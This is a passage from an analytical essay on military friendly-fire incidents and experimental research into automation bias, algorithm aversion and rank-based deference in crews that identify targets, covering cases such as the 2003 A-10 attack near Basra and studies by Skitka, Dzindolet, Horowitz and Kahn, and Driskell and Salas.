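The crew could have tested the pod by pointing it at soldiers who were wearing strobes and whose position they knew. If the pod showed no flashes there either, the lack of flashes on the ridgeline was not evidence that friendly soldiers were absent. The published accounts do not mention anyone trying this, and the crew reportedly assured the controller that they could see strobes.

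Military Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014) reports that one leader on the ground had heard that a group had split off. But according to the investigation, the movement was "not effectively communicated" to the controller or the ground commander. The leader who had heard about the split was best placed to stop the strike. Anyone who knew the pod's limits could also have challenged the inference, but nobody on the radio seems to have known them.

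Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, called the deaths avoidable. He blamed poor communication, a failure to use standard tactics and the team's ignorance of its own equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*. A pilots' forum thread, *Why not the B-1 instead of the A-10* (2014), reproduces a passage, apparently from his report, that describes a "pervasive belief" among aircrews, controllers and ground units that the pod could detect strobes. The passage adds that the relevant manuals did not mention that it could not. If so, the mistake reflects more on how the services taught people to use the pod than on those four fliers.

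The dispute over the cause continued after *60 Minutes* asked whether the bomber's equipment was to blame. Crews defended the pod, and one defender said the issue was "not unique to the B-1," according to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018). The pod's inability to detect strobes and the crew's false belief that it could may both explain the incident. The limitation is harmless to a crew that knows about it, and crews of other aircraft who shared the false belief could have made the same mistake.

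### The A-10 attack, 2003: orange panels

On March 28, 2003, two US A-10 pilots attacked British reconnaissance vehicles near Basra in southern Iraq, killing Lance Corporal Matty Hull and wounding four other soldiers. The vehicles carried orange panels so that coalition pilots could recognize them.

The evidence comes from a cockpit video that the US military had resisted releasing, according to KPBS's *Reviewing a 'Friendly Fire' Case* (2007). A HarpGamer forum thread, *US A-10 friendly fire on UK armour*, reproduces the transcript that the British newspaper The Sun published. At 13:36:36, the pilot with the call sign Popov 35 told a ground controller that he could see several vehicles about 800 meters north of where artillery shells were landing. Twenty-one seconds later, Popov 36 reported a group of four vehicles. "Looks like we got orange panels on them though," he said, and asked whether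 any friendly forces were in the area.

He had noticed the orange color and evidently knew it might mean the vehicles were friendly. The controller then assured the pilots that no friendly forces were that far north. The pilots kept returning to the color, but they decided that it came from rockets, which made the vehicles seem dangerous, and they attacked.

The controller's assurance gave the pilots good reason to doubt that the vehicles were friendly, but the panels still counted as evidence that they were. Suppose that, given the assurance, only one group of vehicles in a hundred there would be friendly, and that pilots see orange panels on 90 percent of friendly groups and think they see them on 1 percent of enemy groups. With these invented numbers, seeing panels lowers the chance that the vehicles were hostile from 99 percent to about 52, which is far too low to justify an attack, even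 for a pilot who fully trusts the controller. Once the pilots had decided that the panels were rockets, they no longer had any evidence against the assurance, so the chance seemed to stay at 99 percent.

The controller's assurance may also have been about another place. Popov 36 asked about "this area" without giving coordinates, and the last location the controller had heard was the one Popov 35 had just described. The controller may have thought both pilots meant the same vehicles. Either pilot could have checked the identification by giving an exact position or making another pass to look at the orange objects. The controller could not see the vehicles, but he could have asked for their coordinates before ruling out friendly forces.

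The US military investigated and brought no charges against the pilots. In March 2007, a British coroner returned a verdict of unlawful killing. These outcomes do not directly contradict each other, because a coroner determines how a person died and does not put anyone on trial.

### Eyes, instruments or the expected target

The A-10 pilots in Iraq did not believe they were seeing panels, which suggests that crews do not generally prefer their eyes to their instruments. But an A-10 pilot in Afghanistan did rely on his eyes in 2006, when he attacked Canadian soldiers, killing one and injuring 36. A Canadian board found that he mistook a garbage fire at their position for his target and did not check it with his targeting pod and head-up display, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

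| Attack | What the crew relied on | What they discounted or lacked | What they had been led to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Controller's assurance | Orange panels they had seen | No friendly forces that far north |
| Afghanistan, 2006 | Sight of a fire | Pod and head-up display | An enemy target in the area |
| Afghanistan, 2014 | No strobes visible through the pod | Any sensor able to detect strobes at that range | Enemy troops wherever there were no strobes |
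| Kunduz, 2015 | Camera view that matched a description | Coordinates, and the absence of weapons | A Taliban-held compound |

Even the Kunduz crew relied only partly on what they saw. They preferred the compound on their screen to the coordinates, but they accepted that the people in it were hostile without seeing anything that suggested it.

The idea that crews prefer whatever evidence fits the target they expect matches all four cases better, but the way the cases were selected favors it. Investigators study strikes that hit the wrong people. Crews rarely fire unless they already believe the target is hostile, so whatever they relied on in these strikes was almost bound to point to an enemy. The sample leaves out strikes in which the crew's expectation was correct and attacks that crews called off because they had doubts.

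Better evidence comes from moments when a crew reinterpreted something that did not fit. In Iraq, the pilots' expectations led them to decide that orange panels, a clear sign of friendly vehicles, were rockets. The Kunduz crew decided that a covered entrance was an arch, stretching a description that was already wrong. The B-1B crew did nothing comparable. They correctly reported that they saw no strobes, and the controller's rule then led to the strike. More skepticism about the target might not have helped them, because they needed to know that the pod could not detect strobes. The 2006 pilot may have had no firm expectation, since the board concluded that he had lost situational awareness.

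The crews in Iraq and Kunduz may also have been deferring to the controller, since they set aside their own observations on the word of someone who could not see the target. Such deference is often sensible, because a controller normally knows far more than a pilot about where friendly forces are. But the controller's statement also created the crew's expectation, so these cases cannot separate the effects of deference and expectation. Separating them would require giving different crews the same information from people of different standing, then showing them the same target.

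## Experiments on people who get automated identification advice

Experimenters can show many people the same target, vary the automated advice that comes with it and count how often the answers change. Investigators cannot rerun a real shootdown with a different label on the screen to make the same comparison. The experiments are less realistic, however, because most participants are students or survey respondents who do not make firing decisions.

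### How well people identify aircraft without help

To judge whether people rely too much on advice, researchers need to know how well those people do without it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practiced on five aircraft, with a clear view, no time limit and immediate feedback, and got an average of 2.65 right. Random guessing would get about 2.5 right.

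Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. A comparison group of 702 people from the earlier survey, who were 25 or younger and had attended university, got 52 percent right. If people either recognize an aircraft or guess, the cadets recognized about 54 percent of the aircraft and the civilians about 4 percent.

These scores measure how well people apply an unfamiliar rule to a picture, so they are a poor guide to how well a trained pilot recognizes a real aircraft. Neither study varied the distance, so the US Army tank exercises mentioned earlier are better evidence on that. After the practice rounds, the researchers gave respondents ten seconds for the easier aircraft and seven for the harder ones, but they also hid more of the harder aircraft, so the effects of viewing time and a blocked view cannot be separated.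 Even seven seconds is about twice as long as Wickson had over Iraq.

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the general public was suitable to test because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The cadets' practice scores contradict that assumption. The scores also affect how to interpret the advice experiments, since a person who is only guessing loses nothing by taking somebody else's answer.

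### Wrong prompts beside accurate gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, compared 80 students doing a simulated flight task, half with an automated monitor and half without. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. The monitor announced events and told students what to do. The experimenters told the students who had it that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the monitor was not.

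Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka reported in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 percent). The monitor had made its users less watchful. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

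The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no second display that could show that the system's label was wrong. The students in Skitka's experiment had a second display and knew that it was always right, but they still followed the wrong prompt about two times in three. So a better display may do little good unless something makes the crew look at it.

According to the published abstract, students without the monitor outperformed those with it, but this was true only of the events on which the monitor failed. Over all 100 events, students with the monitor averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. If students behaved the same way at other failure rates, the monitor would help on balance until it failed on roughly one event in five.

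That calculation weights all errors equally, which is reasonable for pressing the wrong button. If one of the errors is shooting down a friendly aircraft, a few wrong prompts can outweigh many small gains. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a thesis on aided searches for vehicles, also found that the reliability an aid needs before it helps varied substantially, for instance with the type of vehicle. People's trust and sense of workload changed much less than their performance, so they may not have noticed when the aid was hurting their performance.

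Skitka's students estimated that the monitor announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more. The second result fits the theory of diffusion of responsibility, with a machine in place of another person. But these correlations come from only 39 students, who answered the questions after the task. Those who had relied on the monitor may have described it as responsible only in hindsight.

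Professional pilots made a similar error on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the alerting system gave a false engine-fire message, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article does not give the number of pilots. Its account suggests that asking crews how they would treat an automated warning is a poor way to find out what they will do.

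Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students. Working in pairs rather than alone made no difference. She told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions, and they followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. A group that she told they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably better. A third group learned about the two typical errors, missing unannounced events and obeying wrong instructions, and how to avoid them. They did better than the group told they must check, but still followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions, or 43 percent. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

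### Whether the advice comes before or after the person's own answer

Psychologists working with the Army Research Laboratory ran experiments closer to combat identification. In a study described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid indicated whether a soldier was present, and it was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

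When students saw the aid's answer first, their probability of error was 0.27 on slides that the aid got wrong and 0.13 on slides that it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as over-reliance. The gap alone is weak evidence, since anyone who uses a good aid sensibly will do worse when it is wrong. Stronger evidence is that the pattern was the same whatever the aid's reliability, although students should have relied much less on an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than on one that was right 90 percent. Lee and See would call this poor resolution of trust.

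In other experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better, 81 percent chose their own decisions. This is clear algorithm aversion, because they knew the aid was more accurate and lost money by not choosing it.

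The first group relied on the aid too much and the second too little, and Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to when the advice arrived. The comparison is indirect, since one result comes from errors on individual slides and the other from a single choice about payment. If this explanation is right, the timing of advice matters a great deal for crews. The Patriot crew saw the label before forming any view of the track, and nearly everyone in the Vincennes's combat information center heard "F-14" before checking anything for themselves. Asking operators for their own identification first would reduce the influence of a wrong label, but it might also make them more likely to reject a correct one.

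In three later experiments by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance, even when this was unwarranted. Crews who understand why their IFF fails may therefore trust it more in general, when they need to trust it less in the conditions that make it fail.

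### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wrong advice can do more harm when it comes from an aid that is usually right. In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people make targeting decisions with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Some versions recommended a decision, and another only organized the relevant information. Correct automation made people faster. With the 80 percent aid, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came as a recommended decision than when it came as organized information. With the 60 percent aid, both forms of wrong advice reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers to let users inspect the underlying data if they cannot guarantee reliable recommendations.

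Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust in and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, studied an aid for individual soldiers that, like IFF, can only confirm friends and labels everyone else "unknown." In a simulation, 24 people decided whether targets were hostile, and half of them knew how reliable the aid was. Those who knew adjusted their threshold for calling a target hostile more appropriately when the aid's reliability changed. People who trusted the aid's reports more relied on them more, but participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability did not predict how much they relied on it.

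A soldier cannot memorize a reliability figure for every situation, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond identity*, showed the aid's reliability on the display. People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. This approach requires an accurate reliability figure, which the experimenters had because they had programmed the aid. As Ralston warned, accurate figures for real sensors are hard to obtain, and a wrong one would mislead crews all the more because it was on the screen.

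### Advice on aircraft from an algorithm or an analyst

After the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn's respondents identified ten more aircraft under time pressure. After each answer, they usually received an identification from a "team member," either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or change it. The survey described the team member either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training. In one of the nine conditions, respondents got no advice and no chance to change their answers.

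Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often for a well-trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed more often for an algorithm than for a human. People who had got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time on an algorithm's advice, while those who had got all five right did so 18 percent of the time, which is sensible because people who are good at a task need less help. But respondents followed a well-trained human analyst about 24 percent of the time however well they had done in practice.

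Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with a moderate amount of AI knowledge and experience were more likely to follow the algorithm than people with the least or the most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score, and estimated a 20 percent chance of following the algorithm at the lowest score, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the highest. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and experts know its limits.

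The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they relied on the algorithm too much. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so many of the changes were improvements. There were also few people at the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions perfectly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1. The regression for all kinds of advice explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching, so a commander who knew how familiar an operator was with AI could predict almost nothing about what that operator would do with a given label.

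An appendix result is more relevant to judgment. Among respondents who had done poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people corrected a mistake on the algorithm's advice with how often they gave up a right answer. Corrections made up about 50 percent of these changes among those who knew least about AI, which is roughly what random changes would produce, and nearly 70 percent among those who knew most.

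### Cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point in May 2025. The course director invited 529 cadets from the compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part. The researchers counted how often each group followed the algorithm's wrong advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
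|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with algorithm's advice in the count | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Model's estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of percentages for following wrong advice describe much the same errors but are based on different sets of trials. The 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians are shares of all the trials in the count, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of only the trials in which the advice was wrong. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets had about 258 such trials, and 20 errors in 258 is 7.8 percent. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 percent. The model's figures are the better measure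 of how often people accept a wrong identification when they get one.

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians. The model's 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians, do not overlap. The model adjusts for repeated trials by the same person and for differences in practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. With group included in the model, none of these differences predicted who would follow wrong advice.

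Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The researchers argue that the gap made little difference because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is fair for recognizing shapes, but attitudes to an algorithm's advice could have changed in three years. Comparing the cadets with American university students tested in the same year would be a stronger test, and testing cadets before and after a course on AI would be stronger still.

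The cadets may also have followed wrong advice less often because they were better at the task. A civilian who has guessed has good reason to change the answer when a well-tested algorithm disagrees. The model adjusts for practice scores, which should correct for this, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, whatever the advice. The rates were 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. People who seldom change their answers will seldom accept wrong advice, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The best sign that the cadets had some skill at judging advice is that they paid attention to the stated quality of the source. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases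 when the adviser was described as well trained and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training, and they treated algorithms and human analysts almost alike. But the researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well trained was not designed to be more accurate, and respondents got no feedback that could have revealed this. The experiment can therefore show whether people heed a description of reliability but not whether they notice reliability for themselves.

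### Did nearly half of them reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people are far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion would matter for crews, but the counts do not support it well.

The paper states that its analysis covers only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but its counts seem to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and kept their answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received the algorithm's advice in 44 percent of all rounds, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The paper counts 516. Advice that is right half the time will contradict a person's first answer about half the time, so a count of only contradictions should have been about 260. The civilians'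 count of 1,592 is similarly close to their total of about 1,580 easier rounds with the algorithm's advice.

A person could reject correct advice only after starting with a wrong answer, and practice scores suggest how often that happened. If the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they began with the right answer in about 200 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice. They could have rejected correct advice only in the other 60 or so, at most 12 percent of the 516 trials. The same reasoning gives at most about 24 percent for the civilians. The reported figures are close to 45 percent in both groups because about half the advice was correct and most people kept their answers. The figures are therefore a poor measure of distrust, and their similarity does not show that cadets and civilians reject good advice equally often.

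The counts would also fit if the researchers had kept only contradictions but drawn them from both the easier and the harder rounds. The cadets' first answer would then have been wrong in at least 44 percent of the trials counted, although they had got only 23 percent wrong in practice. The harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, could account for part of that gap. Only the trial-level data could show which reading is right. Kahn and colleagues caution that a person who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

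If the count includes people who already agreed with the advice, the finding on wrong advice still holds and may be even stronger. Wrong advice can mislead only people who first answered correctly, and the cadets did so more often than the civilians. The cadets therefore had more chances to be misled, but were misled less often. Until someone recounts the trials, the students who turned down a better aid when money was at stake are stronger evidence of aversion than the 45 percent figure.

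### What these experiments leave out

Horowitz and Kahn's respondents could not make errors of omission, because every piece of advice named the aircraft as friendly or enemy. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A crew's aid may give no warning at all, or may fail to display friendly replies, as the Gettysburg's did. The best evidence on errors of omission in these studies is Skitka's, from students watching gauges, and in her experiments these were the errors that training did not reduce.

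Ten rounds of advice without feedback also cannot build the trust that people develop over months with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Rovira's results fit that pattern. Crews who work with a very reliable system might therefore accept a rare wrong label far more often than the cadets' 8 percent.

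The stakes in these experiments were low and the same for every error. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course for completing the survey, whether or not they answered correctly. Dzindolet's students were told that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious. The aircraft studies also count changing "friendly" to "enemy" and changing "enemy" to "friendly" as the same error, although only the first would lead a crew to fire on its own side. With lives at risk, people might check a hostile label more carefully because they could kill someone, or stick to it more firmly because they could be killed. Having seven seconds to look at a picture creates some time pressure, but it does not reproduce a gunfight or a missile warning.

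The advisers in the aircraft studies also had no rank. The survey varied how well trained they were, but none of them could give an order, and respondents made the final decision alone. On a warship or radar aircraft, a supervisor has often endorsed a label before it reaches the person who must act on it, and anyone who doubts it may have to say so in front of others.

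## Experiments on rank and challenge in crews

Most participants in the automation experiments made their judgments alone. On a warship or radar aircraft, someone else, often of a different rank, is usually watching the same contact, and commanders rely on the extra people to catch mistakes. Experiments on small teams, mostly with students, have tested parts of that assumption.

### A second person at the screen

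In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) asked whether people still rely on automation when more than one person monitors the system. The experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, used the simulated flight task with an unreliable automated monitor. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one student in each pair randomly assigned to be the pilot. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, and both students were told they were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

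Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often perform familiar tasks better when others are present, but they tend to try less hard when a group shares the responsibility. In one experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a computer screen.

In Skitka's experiment, adding a second student made no reliable difference. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the monitor failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If a student working alone performed at those averages, two students who watched independently and corrected each other should have missed about 0.6 events and followed fewer than two wrong instructions. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large.

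The two students were not independent checks on each other, because both saw the same prompt on the same screen. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do. The experimenters recorded only the pilot's responses, so the results do not show whether co-pilots missed the errors or noticed them and kept quiet. Fear of a superior is unlikely to have kept them quiet, because the two were fellow students with randomly assigned roles. In a parallel NASA study, crews of two professional pilots also made these errors, but the researchers did not test pilots working alone, so they could not measure how much the second pilot helped.

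### What stress does to seniors and juniors

Organizational theorists have long argued that groups under stress centralize authority, so that leaders listen less and subordinates defer more. Experiments give this mixed support. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily during a crisis, which fits the claim about deference. But Lanzetta found in 1955 that four-person groups under stress asked for one another's opinions more and competed less for leadership, and Torrance reported that leaders of stressed military teams sought other people's judgments. Both findings conflict with the claim that leaders listen less.

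Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the two accounts against each other on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner he saw over closed-circuit television, but the partner was on videotape. The partner was introduced as either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the student, or Seaman Webster, who ranked below him.

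The pair viewed 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern contained more white. The student gave an answer, saw his partner's answer, and then gave a final one. The researchers chose patterns that people picked about equally often, so the slides gave no real basis for either answer. They made the partner disagree on most slides and counted how often the student kept his first answer.

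The researchers told half the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only the student's own final score would count for the team. Warning signs and exhaust vents made the threat believable, and Navy trainees knew and disliked such drills. No gas was released.

| Student's position | Gave up his answer, no stress | Gave up his answer, under stress |
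|---|---|---|
| Junior to his partner | 43% | 59% |
| Senior to his partner | 27% | 41% |

Juniors deferred more than seniors. Stress made both groups defer more, by 16 and 14 points respectively, a difference far from statistically significant. The results support the centralization claim for juniors, who became more deferential, but contradict it for seniors, who became more open to their partners' answers.

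If both men in a real pair behaved at these rates and decided independently, a disagreement without stress would end with both accepting the senior's answer about 32 percent of the time and the junior's about 15 percent. Under stress, those figures would be 35 and 17 percent, so they would still settle on the senior's answer about twice as often as the junior's. Stress would have a larger effect on how often both men held firm, which would fall from 42 percent of disagreements to 24 percent. That matters for identification because an unresolved disagreement is a good reason to make another pass.

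Driskell and Salas consider the seniors' greater openness good and think it would do harm in few real situations. The Vincennes may be one of them, since the force air warfare officer trusted a petty officer's mistaken reports of a descent. The slides had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether stress made seniors better at accepting good advice or just more willing to accept any advice.

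Driskell and Salas offer two explanations. People under stress may want more information to check their own judgment, or they may want to share the responsibility. In a crew, someone who wants information should give little weight to a colleague who has none, whereas someone who wants to share responsibility may be satisfied with anybody's agreement.

The students also treated rank as a sign of ability, rating the lieutenant's capability at 5.03 on average and the seaman's at 3.76. Because the task gave them no other information to use, it was reasonable to defer to the person they thought more capable. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, distinguishes two forms that centralization might take, in which power concentrates around either the leader or the expert. An experiment that uses rank alone cannot separate them, because participants may assume that the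 senior person is also the expert.

The experiment measured how often students abandoned an answer they had already recorded. Every student had to record an answer before seeing his partner's, so the experiment did not measure how often people stay silent. A junior controller who would give up his own answer in 59 percent of disagreements might be even less likely to volunteer it.

### A leader who hears from specialists

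Leaders of combat crews usually rely on several people who each have part of the evidence. Hollenbeck, Sego and colleagues (1991) built a computer simulation for the Office of Naval Research to study such teams, which they describe in *Team Interactive Decision Exercise for Teams Incorporating Distributed Expertise (TIDE2)*.

Four people, each at a separate screen, watch the airspace around an aircraft carrier. One commands the carrier and leads the team. The others represent an AWACS, a cruiser and a coastal air defense unit. When an aircraft appears, the team has a limited time to choose one of seven responses: ignore, review, monitor, warn, ready, lock on or defend.

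The aircraft has nine attributes, including speed, altitude, direction, range and IFF. Each team member can measure only some of them and learns to convert those measurements into a threat value of 0, 1 or 2. Only two people can measure IFF. The leader can measure relatively few attributes but knows what everyone else can judge. Members can ask one another for data, send readings or type short messages. Each adviser may send the leader one recommendation, which appears on the leader's screen immediately. The leader may follow or disregard it, and running out of time counts as choosing to ignore the aircraft.

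A formula determines the right answer:

threat = 2 × IFF + speed × direction + three more products of paired attributes

The score runs from 0 to 20. Speed and direction are multiplied, and a harmless direction counts as 0, so even an aircraft with the highest value for speed gets no points from that pair if its direction is harmless. Somebody who knows only the speed therefore cannot tell whether it adds to the score. In one example, an aircraft gets 4 points for a very threatening IFF reading, 4 and 2 points from two of the pairs, and none from the other two, for a total of 10.

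The formula is a poor model of IFF. An aircraft with a completely friendly IFF reading could still score 16 out of 20, whereas in the real system a valid encrypted reply would usually be enough to identify it as friendly. The simulation is better understood as a test of how teams combine partial evidence about a threat than of how they tell friends from enemies.

Hollenbeck (1995), in *Multilevel theory of team decision-making*, proposed three team-level factors that should determine how accurate a team is when its leader weighs recommendations from advisers. Team informity is how much of the relevant information the members have. Staff validity is how well the advisers' recommendations predict the correct answer. Hierarchical sensitivity is how well the leader weights those recommendations.

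Researchers can use statistical regression to estimate how strongly each adviser's recommendations influenced the leader's decisions over many aircraft. Repeating the regression with the correct answers in place of the leader's decisions shows how much weight each adviser deserved. The closer the two sets of weights, the better the leader weighted the advice.

Suppose a leader should give the cruiser's advice a weight of 0.6, the AWACS's 0.3 and the coastal unit's 0.1, but instead gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If they recommend 2, 3 and 7 respectively, on a scale from 1 (ignore) to 7 (defend), the correct weights give 2.8, close to "monitor," while the leader's weights give 4.8, close to "ready." The leader ends up closer to firing because he gives too much weight to the least reliable adviser.

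The measure shows which advisers influenced the leader, but not why. A leader may have noticed who had been right before, or may have reasoned that the cruiser had the better instruments. Using the measure also means judging the leader by weights that an analyst can calculate only after seeing the whole series, even though a leader early in the session has little evidence about any adviser.

In *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1998) tested the theory on 380 people in 95 teams. The theory's factors accounted for more than half of the variation in team performance. This is partly a result of the design, because a leader who depends on recommendations is unlikely to do well when they are poor or badly weighted. More usefully, teams that received feedback on these factors did better than teams that did not, although the published summary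 does not separate better advice from better weighting.

A further test on 105 teams, *Accuracy decomposition and team decision-making* (1998), found that the theory held whether the advisers were more or less specialized, but not for every component of accuracy. The components reflect different kinds of error. One team may rank aircraft correctly from least to most threatening but respond too aggressively to all of them, while another may respond correctly on average but get the ranking wrong. When a crew is deciding whether to fire, the first kind of error can be deadly even if the advisers judge relative threat well.

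*A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* keeps the theory's factor for the leader's weighting but replaces the other two with a single one, how well the members predict the correct decision. Its evidence comes from Team-Soar, a computer model of a team. This evidence can show whether the theory is consistent, but not how people of different rank treat one another.

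Researchers at Michigan State University also compared teams that talked face to face with teams that communicated by computer. The face-to-face teams were better informed, gave better recommendations and made more accurate decisions, but leaders of the computer-linked teams weighted their advisers better. Perhaps leaders are less easily swayed by a confident voice when recommendations are written, but the comparison does not establish that. Combat crews mostly talk over radio or internal voice circuits, which fall between the two conditions.

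In every version of this task, the leader gets each adviser's recommendation as a separate item. In 1994, the F-15 lead over Iraq got no recommendation from the AWACS controllers and only "Tally two" from his wingman. The software makes it easy for juniors to tell the leader what they think, so the simulation leaves out the step that failed over Iraq.

### Cockpits, where the junior has to speak or act

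Airlines have studied that step more closely, because a first officer who says nothing can die in the resulting crash. Driskell and Salas describe a 1971 experiment by Harper, Kidera and Cullen in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach of a simulated flight. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

Some first officers may have failed to take over because they hesitated to overrule a superior, while others may not have realized in time that the captain was unwell, since partial incapacity is hard to spot. Driskell and Salas cite the experiment as a sign that emergencies make juniors more passive, but they mention no comparison with routine flights, so their account cannot show how much of the passivity was due to the emergency.

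Crash investigations and flight records also include cases in which junior crew members had useful information but did not press it on the captain. In one incident, a copilot spoke up repeatedly, and the captain answered, "Just look out the damn window." Ruffell Smith's 1979 simulator study found that most errors came from how the crew worked together rather than from any one member's lack of skill.

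Driskell and Salas doubt that training juniors to be more assertive, one proposed remedy, works well on its own. They argue that juniors defer because of their position in the group, and that the same people may speak up readily elsewhere. In experiments by Katz that they cite, assertiveness training made lower-status members take part somewhat more, but higher-status members thought the behavior was inappropriate and reacted with considerable hostility. Elizabeth Cohen had more success with schoolchildren by changing what both the high-status and the low-status children expected of each other and encouraging them to cooperate.

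Katz's study of relations between Black and white Americans and Cohen's study of a classroom are both distant from a military crew. A captain has official authority and remains responsible for the aircraft whatever anyone expects of the first officer. The results still give a reason to train seniors as well as juniors, because a junior who has learned to challenge will probably stop if the first few challenges are rebuked.

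Crew resource management, which airlines and air forces adopted, follows this approach by training the whole crew to share information and use everyone's knowledge. Johnson, in *Human Error and Group Work*, quotes a finding that captains of more effective crews, which made fewer operational or procedural errors, voiced more plans, asked for more information and used more of it in their decisions than captains of weaker crews. When a captain states his plan, the first officer can compare it with what he sees and object more easily. The AWACS's Airborne Command Element had expected the same of the F-15 pilots when he waited for them to state their intentions.

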